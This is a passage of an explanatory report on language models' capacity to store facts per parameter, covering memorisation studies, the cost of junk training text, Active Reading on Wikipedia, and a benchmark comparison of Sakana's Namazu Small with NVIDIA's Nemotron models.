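A model may store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions about half the people in the biographies and tested them on questions about the other half. Models trained on varied biographies could use most of the facts they had stored to answer the questions. In earlier work, the same researchers had trained models on a single biography per person, repeated word for word. Those models could recite the text but answered almost none of the questions.

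### Why estimates per parameter differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of 64-token strings. Every token was picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each carried 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. As the sets grew larger, the amount a model stored rose, then levelled off when the model was full.

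The gap probably exists mainly because the two studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model stores about its text. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, though their models also had to learn how English sentences express them. *It's All Training* gives a similar explanation. The models also differed in size and amount of training, and each figure comes from one training method, so models trained with a better method might store more.

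*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained models on random labels and found a much lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter. All three studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so that conclusion is safer than any particular figure for bits per parameter. For facts written in ordinary sentences, 2 bits seems the most relevant estimate.

### How much room a small model has

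This is what the different rates imply for three models from earlier comparisons, in billions of bits:

| Model | Parameters | Facts seen 1,000 times (2 bits) | Facts seen 100 times (1 bit) | Random strings (3.6 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 28 | 14 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 252 |

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the total is close to that, phi-1.5 could hold a fifth of it, a 7-billion-parameter model could just hold all of it, and phi-4 could hold twice as much. Storage would therefore limit a model of phi-1.5's size even if its training text were perfect.

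This estimate is rough. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and textbooks at 16 billion (100,000 books of 160,000 words each), but their conversion from words to bits is largely a guess. Wikidata, a public database that covers many things too obscure for an encyclopaedia article, is far larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes over the data, to memorise all of it. No current small model is close to that size. Real models also use parameters for grammar, code and other languages, and nobody knows how many.

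Real models nevertheless seem to recall fewer facts than they have room for. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the Wikipedia entities they were tested on.

Compression gives a further hint that models aren't full. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced each parameter to 8 bits after training, their models lost almost no capacity, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. NVIDIA publishes scores for a 4-bit copy of its 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The copy scores 16.6 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, and 81.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 17.5 and 81.9% for the original. A full model should have lost much more, unless NVIDIA's compression method does far less damage than the one Allen-Zhu and Li used.

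### Facts that appear too rarely

Allen-Zhu and Li count each appearance of a fact in training as one exposure, however it is worded. Capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact to 1 bit with 100. They suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia could easily expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times. A more obscure fact, such as a minor painter's birth month, might appear only twice.

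*LMEnt* (2025) pre-trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, using less than 5% as many tokens as comparable models. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text, the LMEnt models scored 66%, against 73% for SmolLM-1.7B, a general model. On all questions, they scored 7.4%, against 14.9%. *LMEnt* attributes the difference mostly to rare facts. But scores vary far more with how often a fact appears than with the choice of model, since SmolLM also answers most questions about common facts correctly and fails on nearly all the others.

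A small model doesn't necessarily learn a fact that appears in its training data. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) found that 3,449 of the 4,326 questions in the SimpleQA benchmark have a source page on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses for pre-training. Yet the base model Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7.4% of those 3,449 questions correctly.

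A curated collection can also leave out a fact, and then spare capacity doesn't help the model. LittleLearner's filter, for example, left out most of what pupils learn after Grade 5.

A model may also fail to give a fact it has stored as an answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that models' factual errors come mainly from failures to recall stored facts. If so, a low SimpleQA score understates how much a model has stored, and training it on questions about the same facts might help it recall some of them.

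### The cost of junk text

Web collections mix useful facts with a great deal of text that nobody will ask about. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li made the useful biographies one-eighth of the training text. The rest was biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so large that most of them never appeared. The useful biographies appeared as often as before, so training was eight times as long.

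These are the approximate capacities for useful facts, worked out from the factors they report:

| Exposures per useful fact | The other seven-eighths of the text | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1 |
| 100 | 100 million other people | 0.05 |
| 300 | 100 million other people | 0.33 |
| 600 | 100 million other people | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 100 million other people | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1,000 other people, repeated | 1 |
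| 100 | 100 million other people, with useful text marked | 0.5 |
| 300 | 100 million other people, with useful text marked | 1 |

At 100 exposures, the junk cut capacity for useful facts twentyfold. Text that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm, so the loss comes from new facts that rarely recur. The model probably keeps adjusting its parameters to fit these facts, which disturbs the useful ones before it has learned them well. Ordinary web pages fall between the two extremes, so the loss from them should be less than twentyfold.

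The result strongly supports curation, especially for rare facts and short training runs. FineWeb-Edu's filter discards more than nine-tenths of the tokens it processes, a slightly higher share than the junk in this experiment. But the experiment's junk can be discarded without loss because no test question is about those 100 million people, whereas a discarded web page may hold the answer to a trivia question. Phi-4's developers saw this trade-off when replacing synthetic text with web pages raised TriviaQA scores but lowered MMLU scores.

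Marking good sources may avoid some of the trade-off. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss of capacity shrank from twentyfold to twofold. The model learned to favour the text after the token without any explanation of what the token meant. They suggest that developers could get the same effect by putting a page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of its text.

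### Facts need parameters more than code does

Factual knowledge should depend more on a model's size than reasoning does, because a model has to store any fact it can't work out from a rule. A model that has learned to multiply, for example, doesn't have to store the product of every pair of numbers, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this by dividing fixed computing budgets differently between model size and training data. For example, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. They used nine budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For each budget, they looked for the size of the model that assigned the highest probability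 to right answers.

Larger models trained on fewer tokens did best on questions that require knowledge, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the factual subjects in MMLU, while smaller models trained on more tokens did best on programming tasks, which served as a proxy for reasoning.

The training text could have caused this, because 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill made larger models better suited to that skill, but when the shares were equal, knowledge still required more parameters than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress. This check used only the smallest budget, and programming is only one kind of reasoning, so the result may not apply to everything that MMLU and ARC test.

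Developers of small models usually fix a small size and add trillions of training tokens, an approach that suits code. Vollmer's scores for two recent base models show that from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Qwen3.5-2B, the MMLU score rises by 31% after correcting for chance, while the TriviaQA score rises by 68%. This is the kind of gap one would expect from that approach.

### Small models that studied Wikipedia

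The best counter-evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who improved a small model's recall by changing only how its training text presented the material. In their method, Active Reading, a language model reads a page and proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline, writing a quiz or linking the page to something the model has already learned. The model then carries out each proposal, and the outputs become training text.

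They started with the Wikipedia pages behind the 3,449 SimpleQA questions, about 0.1% of the encyclopaedia. These are Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the questions after further training on different versions of those pages:

| Training text | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 |
| The pages themselves, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
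| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The model has the same number of parameters in every row, so limited storage can't explain why it could recall so little from these pages before. The way the facts were presented in training made a large difference, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about biographies repeated word for word. However, the 66.3% is the score of a specialized model, because Lin and colleagues trained it on pages they knew contained the answers and used a prompt that specified the kind of test to prepare for.

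They then tried the whole of Wikipedia. From 6 million articles, they generated a trillion tokens, mixed them with as much ordinary pre-training text and made four passes, 8 trillion tokens in all. The result, WikiExpert, is still a fine-tuned general model, since Llama had already had its own pre-training. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
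|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 9.1 | 33.2 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert beats a model 50 times its size on SimpleQA, but trails it by 10 points on Natural Questions and 14 on TriviaQA. Active Reading covers obscure and famous subjects alike, so it helps most with facts that ordinary text rarely mentions. The more popular facts in TriviaQA already appear many times in large models' training data. Size alone isn't decisive, though, since Qwen2.5 72B scores less than 2 points above Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA.

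Recall also fell when the material grew from a few thousand pages to all of Wikipedia. WikiExpert correctly answered fewer than 30% of the questions with a Wikipedia source, even assuming all its correct answers were to those questions, compared with 66% for the specialist. One possible reason is storage, because 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of what Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Another possible reason is that WikiExpert had less generated text about each page.

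A smaller experiment favours the second explanation. When Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages to the training data, the model recalled less from the SimpleQA pages. Its recall recovered after they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary text, without training the model any longer on the SimpleQA pages. Recall should not have recovered if the model had run out of capacity. Lin and colleagues don't know why the ordinary text helped.

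*It's All Training* mentions a similar result at a much smaller scale. Ye and others (2026, in work separate from LIMO) pre-trained a 110-million-parameter model on annotated Wikipedia text, and it recalled facts about entities as well as a model ten times its size.

### Namazu Small and a model four times its size

A recent announcement shows how far recall can lag behind other abilities. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model with a higher average score on 25 tests than NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Sakana AI started from the base model of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which was pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025), then did its own continued pre-training and later training. The comparison is therefore about what further training adds to a general model.

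Neither MMLU nor MMLU-Pro is among the 25 tests. The nearest substitute is JMLE, Japan's medical licensing examination, which is multiple-choice. The group averages below follow from Sakana AI's individual scores:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | Namazu Small (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 tests | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| 9 tests of web search and research | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
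| 8 tests of using supplied text and following instructions | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| 8 knowledge tests | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 9.1 | 18.1 | 6.8 |
| JMLE | 88.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 |
| Japanese SimpleQA | 9.2 | 24.9 | 8.0 |

Within NVIDIA's model family, the larger model scores 7 points higher than the smaller one on the medical examination and twice as high on SimpleQA Verified. Both models score close to the maximum on the examination, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The smaller model gets 12% of the questions wrong, more than twice the larger model's 5%.

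Nano and Namazu Small are a more informative comparison because they share a base model. Sakana AI's training raised the examination score by 4 points and the overall average by 10, but it didn't improve recall on either version of SimpleQA. The fall from 9.1 to 6.8 on SimpleQA Verified is about equal to the margin of error for 1,000 questions, but the 11-point gap to Nemotron 3 Super is far larger. Sakana AI acknowledges that its model gained little on questions it has to answer without outside information.

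Namazu Small does beat Super on one knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, by 44.8 to 32.5. Depending on how the evaluator scores it, the test can penalise wrong answers more than refusals, so Namazu Small may have scored higher because it guessed less.

Sakana AI chose the tests, and a different selection could easily reverse a 4-point lead. Seventeen of the 25 tests measure how well a model researches with search, uses supplied text or follows instructions, all abilities the company trained for. The model's weights were not yet public in late November, according to *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026), so outsiders couldn't rerun the tests then.

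### Looking facts up instead

A small model can make up for poor recall by searching. On BrowseComp, which tests finding hard-to-locate information on the web, Namazu Small scores 73.5% and Nemotron 3 Super 36.1%. For someone with a network connection, this lead may well matter more than the 11 points Namazu Small loses on SimpleQA Verified. Search also gives access to facts missing from the training text, which extra parameters can't provide.

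*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes the idea much further by removing the names of people, places and other entities from the training text, so that small models learn how language works without learning facts about particular entities. When such a model answers a question, a program hides the names in the question and the evidence, then restores them in the answer. The aim is for the model to rely on the evidence it receives rather than on facts it only partly learned in training.

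But a model still has to be able to use the text it finds. With the right Wikipedia page in the prompt, the base model Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of Lin and colleagues' questions correctly, no more than their specialist did from memory. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version answered 91%. Some of that gap may come from instruction fine-tuning, but the result still suggests that a search engine alone won't make a small model match a large one. Nemotron 3 Super also outscores Namazu Small on some of the search tests, including a 7-point lead on SealQA.

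Search makes a system slower and more complicated, and the retrieved pages take up memory while the model processes them. Lin and colleagues add that simple search works poorly for indirect questions, where choosing what to look up requires connecting several facts. A robot or phone without a network connection can search only the documents stored on it, so the facts stored in the model itself matter most on the devices that small models would suit best.
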